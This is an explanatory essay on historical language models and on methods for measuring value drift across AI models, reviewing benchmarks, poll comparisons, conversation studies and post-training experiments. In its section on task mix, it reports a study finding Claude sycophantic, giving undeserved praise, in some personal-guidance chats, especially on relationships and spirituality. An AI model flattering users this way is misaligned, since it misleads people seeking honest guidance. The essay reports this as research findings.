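Talkie's training corpus differs from its twin's in more than date. Talkie's consists of printed matter that editors or officials approved, and it is full of scanning errors. The twin's consists of web pages, including shop pages and blogs. If Talkie completes a sentence about duty more sternly than its twin does, the reason could be that people were sterner before 1931 or that books and court judgments are sterner than blogs. Separating these explanations would require a third model trained on recent books, newspapers, patents and case law in the same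 proportions as Talkie's corpus.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) included both models in a test of how well models represent English writing from 1831 to 1930. The test has 866 questions drawn from 187 texts, and each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the start of Western education in India. The correct answer follows Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, who credited Indians. One wrong answer is a passage from an 1882 report by the colonial government, which credits Macaulay. Both sources are authentic English texts from the period, so a model can represent its period well and still give the wrong group's view.

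In the first part of the test, Underwood and colleagues measured whether a model assigned a higher probability to the authentic answer than to the wrong ones. In the second part, models wrote their own answers, and Claude models judged these against authentic passages and wrong answers.

| Model | Authentic answer ranked first, missing text | Authentic answer ranked first, passages for a stated context | Score for passages the model wrote itself |
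|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 39.5% | 24.9% | 12.6 |
| Talkie, conversational version | 37.4% | 23.8% | 32.9 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 | not tested | not tested | 71.7 |

Talkie's base model did best of all the models in the first part, and its lead over the twin shows that it learned something from the old text, though much of that may be style. Underwood and colleagues note that modern models can do worse than chance on these questions because they assign low probability to period prose, whatever its content. Talkie could therefore beat its twin without having learned more about what people believed.

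In the second part, commercial models scored much higher. Even GPT-5.6, though, scored well below the 90 that authentic passages would average on the scale for written passages. GPT-5.4's score on these passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when it was given the wrong context for each question, which suggests that the scores reflect sensitivity to who is supposed to be writing.

The best models still make errors that cause problems for anyone studying values. Underwood and colleagues found that these models exaggerate how much old prose departs from present-day norms, for instance by making female characters too pious. Someone who used such a model to measure the decline of piety would overestimate it. Talkie's conversational version has a different weakness: its passages seem on average about 13 years too recent for the date requested.

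### Comparing Talkie with the first opinion polls

Chronologic compares models with published writing, which Underwood and colleagues acknowledge over-represents elites. Polls reflect the general population more closely. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie's moral verdicts with some of the oldest available polls.

They turned survey questions into unfinished sentences for Talkie to complete with a judgement. They tested several wordings first, because Talkie's completions treated "for a woman to end a pregnancy" as meaning childbirth. The twelve topics included married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, spanking and marriage between people of different races. They sampled each verdict 25 times and used the majority direction. Eight topics came from Gallup questions first asked between the mid-1930s and 1969. Talkie's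 verdicts matched the majority of the public on five of these eight, or on five of seven if abortion is excluded because the poll had asked about a specific case.

Flipping a coin for each topic would match at least five of eight polls 36% of the time, and at least five of seven 23% of the time, so the result is no evidence that Talkie's verdicts track public opinion. It isn't strong evidence that they don't, either, because there are only eight questions and the polls all came after 1930. If Talkie disagrees with a poll from the 1960s, public opinion may have changed between 1930 and the poll. Yakura and colleagues likewise treat the agreement as evidence about the model's "voice", not as a test against the opinion of its own time.

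The paper is also unclear about which version of Talkie gave the verdicts. According to one appendix, the experiment used the conversational version, but according to another, the historical model had no conversational training. If the conversational version was used, the etiquette manuals may have influenced the verdicts.

### An experiment on 240 living people

Yakura and colleagues used the verdicts mainly to test how talking to Talkie affects people today. They recruited 240 adults in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned them to Talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with their model, then tried to predict its verdicts and reasons on four of the topics. Before and after this, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being "kind, honest, nice, and good".

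At first, both groups rated people of a century ago above people today. The Talkie group's average rating of people 100 years ago then fell from 5.49 to 4.66, and the gap with people today disappeared. The GPT-5.5 group's rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Neither group significantly changed its rating of people today. Yakura and colleagues concluded that talking to Talkie had reduced the illusion of moral decline.

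The participants' opinion clearly changed, but their new opinion may not be more accurate. The survey evidence against moral decline starts well after 1930, so it cannot show how kind or honest people were then. The study also used topics on which attitudes have changed a lot, and the two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve. Talkie, for example, described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful". Someone who reads that may well think worse of people in 1930, but a population can hold such views about race and still value honesty as much as people do now. Yakura and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

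The two groups also differed in more than the date of their models' training text. GPT-5.5 is much more capable than Talkie, and only the Talkie group knew that it was talking to a historical model. Yakura and colleagues suggest using Talkie's modern twin as the control in a future study. That would remove the difference in size, although participants might still react to being told that a model is historical.

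The experiment is good evidence about how living people respond to a historical model. Sessions with a median length of 22 minutes led participants to revise their opinion of a whole generation, based on answers from a model that had matched five of eight polls. Yakura and colleagues told participants afterwards that the answers did not represent the researchers' views. A museum or school that used such a model would also need to explain that the answers are not a sample of what people in 1930 thought.

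### What historical models can support

Historical models can best support claims about writing. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking advice from a conduct book of 1910 and using a model to measure how probable it is in different decades, countries and genres. Advice that seems improbable in conduct books but normal in novels may describe behaviour that was common but still officially disreputable. This would extend to whole sentences the method of plotting "duty" separately for law, religion and fiction. Underwood and colleagues do not think any current model is accurate enough for this.

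Historians can already use such models to find leads. A model might produce an argument against married women's paid work that a historian had not thought of, and the historian could then look for it in newspapers of the time. If nobody made the argument, the historian has lost an afternoon. The evidence still comes from the documents, so it matters less whose views the model represents.

Models of a single author are easier to check. Yakura and colleagues propose training a model further on one person's writings up to a certain date, then comparing its answers with what that person wrote later. At least for people who wrote a lot, this comparison would show whether the model had learned the author's outlook or only their style.

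Yakura and colleagues also suggest a series of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 2000. The series would support claims about change over time only if each model learned from the same kinds of text in the same proportions. Otherwise, a growing share of newspapers or novels could look like a change in morals. Preferably, each model would also learn only from the decades just before its cutoff, since the later models would otherwise still be trained on most of the earlier text.

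Claims about whole populations should be checked against polls from the same years as the text. Luo and colleagues mention a family of models called Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and Gallup's polls began in 1935. A researcher could therefore train a model with a 1946 cutoff, leaving newspaper reports of the polls out of its training text, and then ask it the poll questions from 1935 to 1946. With 50 yes-or-no questions, the model would have to match the majority on at least 32 for luck to be an unlikely explanation. It should also do better than a similar model trained on modern text, because on many questions the majority view hasn't changed since the 1940s. A good result would apply only to the kinds of people Gallup interviewed. Extending it to 1850 would mean assuming that published writing represented the public as well then as it did in the 1940s.

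## Measuring whether a model's values have changed

The sixth premise is that a model's answers measure its values. People rely on it when they put the same poll question to a model of 1913 and a model of 1946, or to last year's chatbot and this year's. The premise is hardest to defend when the aim is to detect a change, because answers also vary with question wording and, in records of real use, with what people ask about.

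### What value drift means

Value drift is a change over time in the expressed values of a model or a series of models. "Claude has become more cautious" is too vague to test until someone says which two models they are comparing, on what test and against what baseline. Let V(M, T) be the share of model M's answers on test T that express a value such as caution. The drift from model A to model B is then

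V(B, T) − V(A, T)

with the same test in both terms. The test includes the exact wording of the questions, the settings for generating answers, and the person or program that classifies them. The model includes any standing instructions from its developer, since these can change its answers without further training.

The baseline in this formula is the earlier model. Many studies use people as the baseline instead and report how far a model's answers are from those of, say, Americans. That distance can stay the same even when the model has changed. If half of Americans agree with a statement and the model's rate of agreement rises from 40% to 60%, the model has moved by 20 percentage points but is 10 points from the public both times. The distance can also change because public opinion has changed.

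A model's values can appear to change because of differences in the pretraining corpus, post-training, the test, or the mix of conversations that researchers sampled. Only the corpus and post-training alter the model. A new release may change both at once, and people may use it for different work, so researchers cannot separate these sources with a simple before-and-after comparison.

### When the users change and the model doesn't

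Suppose a model expresses care for the user in 30% of advice chats and 2% of coding chats. If 60% of its chats are advice and 40% are coding, the overall rate is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 2, or 18.8%. If coding grows to 70% of chats, the overall rate falls to 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2, or 10.4%. Anyone tracking only the overall rate would conclude that the model had lost nearly half its warmth, even though the model hasn't changed. A change in the mix of genres affects word counts in the same way.

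The mix of chats can also hide a real change. Suppose the developer releases a successor that expresses care in 33% of advice chats and 3% of coding chats. Both rates are higher than the old model's, but because coding makes up 70% of chats, the successor's overall rate is 12.0%, far below the old model's original 18.8%.

Real rates differ between topics by similar amounts. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic, for instance by giving undeserved praise, in 9% of these chats overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Adding one relationship chat for every nine existing guidance chats would raise the overall rate to 10.6%, even if the model stayed the same.

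### Counting values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic counted the values that Claude expressed in actual use. They started with a random sample of 700,000 chats from 18 to 25 February 2025. One Claude model picked out the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. Another named the values Claude had shown in each chat, in one to four words apiece, along with any values the user had stated. It also classified whether Claude had supported, reframed or resisted the user's values. To protect privacy, no person read the chats, and the team discarded any feature found in only one or a few chats.

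The result was a list of 3,307 values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the subjective chats, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%. Most of the others were rare and tied to particular tasks. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of chats, typically when the user wanted harmful or explicit content.

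Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 chats that users had sent in as feedback, and accepted the list of Claude's values 98.8% of the time. It is easier to accept an existing list than to produce the same one independently, and the team did not measure how often the reviewers agreed with each other.

A harder problem is that the labels can fail to distinguish what Claude writes from what it favours. If a user asks for a prayer, the labelling model may record "religious devotion" as one of Claude's values, and Huang and colleagues concede that this label is arguable. A rise in requests for prayers would then make Claude look more devout. Any writer can mention a value without holding it, but the problem is worse here because the user chooses the subject.

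Data from a single week cannot show drift, but Huang and colleagues also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, 3.7 Sonnet, and with 3 Opus. They repeated the comparison within two kinds of task. The task figures in the first column come from the main sample, which was 91% 3.5 Sonnet.

| Claude's response to the user's values | 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong resistance, all subjective chats | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
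| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Strong support, all subjective chats | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software development | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |

Overall, Opus strongly resisted its users about three times as often as 3.5 Sonnet did, but within each of the two tasks it did so less often than 3.5 Sonnet. Huang and colleagues write that Opus's more "values-laden" tendencies persist when they control for the task. That is true of strong support in creative writing, but the table doesn't show it for strong resistance.

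Task mix may not explain the whole gap. Creative writing made up 15.3% of the Opus sample, so it contributed about 1.2 of Opus's 9.5 points of resistance (0.153 × 7.9), and software contributed nothing. The rest must have come from tasks that the team did not match across models, the largest of which was writing academic papers. Opus may be stricter on those tasks, or its users may have asked for more things that any Claude model would refuse.

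Comparing the two Sonnet models is closer to a test of drift, because one replaced the other. Strong resistance fell from 3.0% to 2.1% overall, though it rose slightly in creative writing. A change in the mix of tasks alone could produce a fall of this size. At 3.5 Sonnet's rates, moving a tenth of all chats from creative writing (9.4%) to software (0.7%) would lower the overall rate by 0.87 percentage points. But the samples came from consecutive weeks, so a shift that large would be surprising unless people chose the new model for different work.

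The obvious remedy is to break down every result by model, task and value together. Anthropic's privacy tool makes this difficult because it returns totals for groups of chats and, by default, relates only two attributes at a time. Adding a third requires rerunning the whole extraction on each part of the sample.

### The round of 2026

A later round, published in July 2026 as Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, controlled for much more. The team sampled 309,815 subjective chats, about 5,000 for each combination of three newer models and 20 languages. They had merged the 3,307 values into 339, and a Claude model marked each one as present or absent in every chat. They then adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the user's own values, and looked for groups of values that tended to appear together.

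This produced four axes, including one from deference to caution and one from warmth to rigor. Opus 4.6 was 0.09 standard deviations towards deference, and its successor Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution, a difference of 0.33. If chats follow a bell curve along the axis, a random chat with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Opus 4.6 about 59% of the time. The change is therefore small compared with the variation between chats, but users could well notice it over many conversations.

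The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes the method's limits. The four axes account for only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and was also one of the three models compared. Anthropic tested the labelling on 800 chats translated into eight languages and could not rule out some bias between languages. The results match users' and staff's impressions of each model, but The Decoder notes that agreement with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check.

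The adjustment is also only as good as its categories. "Relationship advice" covers both a forgotten birthday and a violent partner. If people with harder problems tend to choose Opus 4.7, the model will look more cautious even after an adjustment for task and topic.

The difference between the 2025 and 2026 figures is weak evidence of a change in Claude's values, because the method and the sample both changed. In the first round, a Claude model named values freely in a sample that mirrored actual traffic. In the second, a different Claude model labelled values from a fixed list, and the sample gave each of the 20 languages equal weight. Comparisons within the second round are much safer.

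### Which stage of training moves the answers

Anthropic does not yet know which training decisions caused the differences it found. Bhatia and colleagues could study causes because they trained the models themselves. They saved copies of each model at intervals during post-training and asked every copy the same 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Because the questions stayed the same, a change in the mix of questions could not explain a change in the answers. They generated five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two members of the team checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

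Drift magnitude measures the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage. Drift time measures the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability nears its peak or low point.

The team started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They trained copies of these models on one of two collections of example answers. In WildChat, which consists of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, 72.3% of the relevant answers were neutral. In Alpaca, a machine-written collection, 67% were supportive. The models shifted towards the most common stance in their training data. On immigration, the smallest Llama's neutrality rose by 38 points after training on WildChat, and it moved 15 points towards support after training on Alpaca.

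Some of the change measured in the first tenth of training may come from the model learning to answer questions at all, rather than from a change in its values. Base models do not reliably answer questions, so the team added the word "Response:" to their prompts. The study's strongest evidence is that WildChat and Alpaca produced different models. Learning to answer cannot explain that difference, since both models started from the same base and were asked the same questions.

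Bhatia and colleagues tested the preference stage with two popular collections of answer pairs and concluded that it causes "minimal to no value drift", but their results were less uniform than that. With one collection, support on climate change rose by 20 points under one training algorithm, 27 under another and 1 under a third. On immigration, the largest rise was 18 points, more than Alpaca's example answers had produced in the small Llama.

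The changes tended to be small because the preferred and rejected answers in these collections usually take the same stance and differ in style or length. To test this explanation, the team took 9,453 prompts from the same two collections, had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each, and told the algorithms to prefer the supporting one. For the small Llama on immigration, the results depended heavily on the algorithm:

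- PPO, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, left support unchanged.
- SimPO, which has little further effect once the preferred answer leads by a set margin, raised support by 15 points.
- DPO, which compares the model with its starting point but learns from the pairs directly, raised it by 53.

The preference stage can change a model's values substantially when the responses in each pair express different values and the algorithm allows it. A developer who changes only the algorithm could therefore cause value drift unintentionally. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so their results compare the stages of post-training but do not show how much of a finished model's values come from the pretraining corpus.

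### How far survey questions can be trusted

Small choices in how researchers ask fixed questions can also change the result. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. The main measure is the mean squared difference, across the questions, between a model's answer and a country's average answer, with all answers scaled from 0 to 1. By this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart.

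Libovický measured the distance between the answers of the model Mistral and those of the American public. When Mistral explained its reasoning first and its answers were sampled at random many times, the distance was 0.022, as small as the distance between some Western countries. When it explained its reasoning but always chose the most probable next token, the distance was 0.188, nearly three times that between Germans and Iranians. Anyone who tested last year's model one way and this year's the other would therefore report a large drift, even if the model had not changed.

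The number of answers sampled from the model also matters. Libovický needed about 100 samples for a stable result, while most earlier studies used 1 to 10. For a single yes-or-no question on which a model is evenly split, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five answers and 5 points with 100. Averaging over many questions, as Bhatia and colleagues did, reduces this error, but the results for individual questions remain unreliable.

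Wording, order and format also affect a model's answers. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) varied the phrasing of World Values Survey questions and the arrangement of the answers, and found that models tended to favour the last option. Röttger and others (2024) showed that a model can answer differently when it has to pick from a list than when it can write freely.

A researcher who tracks only a model's average match with human answers can also record an improvement and miss a larger loss of diversity. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six models on World Values Survey answers and had them play respondents from 14 countries. All six matched the real respondents better after training. But their diversity scores, which measure how much answers differ between respondents from different countries, fell from a range of 17 to 32 to below 11. Real people scored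 37.9. The models had learned to give the most popular answer for nearly everyone.

Libovický found something similar without any extra training. People's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, someone who wants a larger role for religion is also more likely to hold certain views about mothers and work. When Mistral's average answers were closest to the American averages, the correlations between its answers were much further from the American pattern than those of any country in the comparison.

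Survey tests have defenders, however. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?*, compared answers across paraphrases, translations and formats, and found models relatively consistent, though less so on controversial topics. Libovický recommends letting the model reason before it answers, sampling at least 100 times and reporting several measures, rather than giving up surveys. People's answers to polls are also sensitive to wording, and pollsters still measure trends by asking the same question in the same words for decades.

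That last argument is a good one for studies of drift. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high still shows whether a room has warmed up. Similarly, if a question's wording shifts both models' scores towards "agree" by the same amount, subtracting one score from the other removes the shift. A flawed test may therefore be better at measuring change than at measuring how close a model is to Americans.

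The cancellation fails if training has changed how a model reacts to the test. Korpman (2026) gives an example in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* Anthropic has a recurring test in which two copies of a model talk to each other, and early versions often slid into spiritual language. Opus 4.5 did so in only 5% of these conversations, but when Korpman had a single copy produce a monologue instead, the rate was 98%. The monologue rate fell only later, to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8, and other prompts could often still bring the behaviour back. The tendency did weaken, but later and less completely than the original test suggested.

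Direct questions don't show how a model behaves when nobody mentions values. A model may favour equality in a questionnaire and still write stories in which only men have careers. Libovický knows of no method that would guarantee a link between questionnaire answers and behaviour. In *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood put 55 survey items to Claude both as direct questions and as requests for advice, so the two sets of answers can be compared. Even if both changed consistently, the change could be in how the model turns what it represents into an answer. Laubrock found that post-training can alter this step.

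### A design that separates the sources

A sound study would ask both models the same questions in several wordings, some as survey items and some as requests for advice, with the answer options in random order. It would report the difference between the models under each wording. Differences of 12, 9, 14 and 11 points suggest a real change. Differences of 30, −5, 19 and 2 have the same average, but they mean that the result depends on the phrasing.

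A small university group can afford this part. Asking 50 questions in four wordings each, with 25 answers per wording, requires 5,000 answers per model. The full set of 550 questions would require 55,000, and Bhatia and colleagues had already limited themselves to 550 because of the cost of classifying the answers with GPT-4o. People also need to check a sample of the classifications, preferably without knowing which model wrote which answer.

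Researchers should report results from real conversations separately for each type of task, then give a total that holds each task's share fixed. In the care example, holding coding's share at 40% would give the successor a rate of 21.0% and the old model 18.8%, which correctly shows the successor as warmer. This takes many chats. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 33% in advice chats, a researcher needs about 3,800 of them from each model. The 2026 round had about 5,000 chats for each model and language, spread over every type of task.

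Mostly only developers can do this, because they hold the records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies and analysed the results, while the company collected the data for them. Public collections of chats are open to anyone but lean towards casual use. Outsiders can also send the opening messages from such a collection to both models, so that both receive the same mix. This works only for the first reply, because what a real user writes next depends on that reply.

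To help catch faults in the test, researchers rerun the old, unchanged model whenever they test a new one, using the same questions, settings and classifier. If the old model's score has moved since last time, something other than the model has changed. Rerunning the old model doubles the cost of testing. Anyone can rerun an open model if they have kept its files, but outsiders who study a commercial model depend on the developer to keep the old version available.

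A developer can also send a random share of current users to the old model. With coding at 70% of use, the old model would express care in 10.4% of its chats and the successor in 12.0%. The 1.6-point gap is genuine drift because users were assigned to the models at random. Random assignment also prevents bias from people with harder problems choosing a particular model, which adjusting for task cannot do. The drawback is that some users get an older model for a while.

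None of this shows whether a real drift came from the corpus or from post-training. Finding out requires retraining the model with only the data mix varied. The smallest complete experiment uses four models, one for each pairing of the old or new pretraining corpus with the old or new post-training. Changing one ingredient at a time would miss interactions between the two. Tice and colleagues found such an interaction when documents about badly behaved AI had opposite effects before and after post-training. Each pairing also needs several runs from different random starting points to show how much models differ by chance.

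Retraining is by far the most expensive part. Bhatia and colleagues did the post-training half with models of up to 8 billion parameters, on a university budget and shared computers. A well-funded research group could train several small models from scratch, though a large model may not respond to the same change of data in the same way. Only the developer of a leading commercial model could repeat its pretraining, and four full runs would be hard to justify for one measurement. A more realistic plan is to use small models to find which changes to the corpus matter, then look for the same drift between large models that the developer was going to train anyway.
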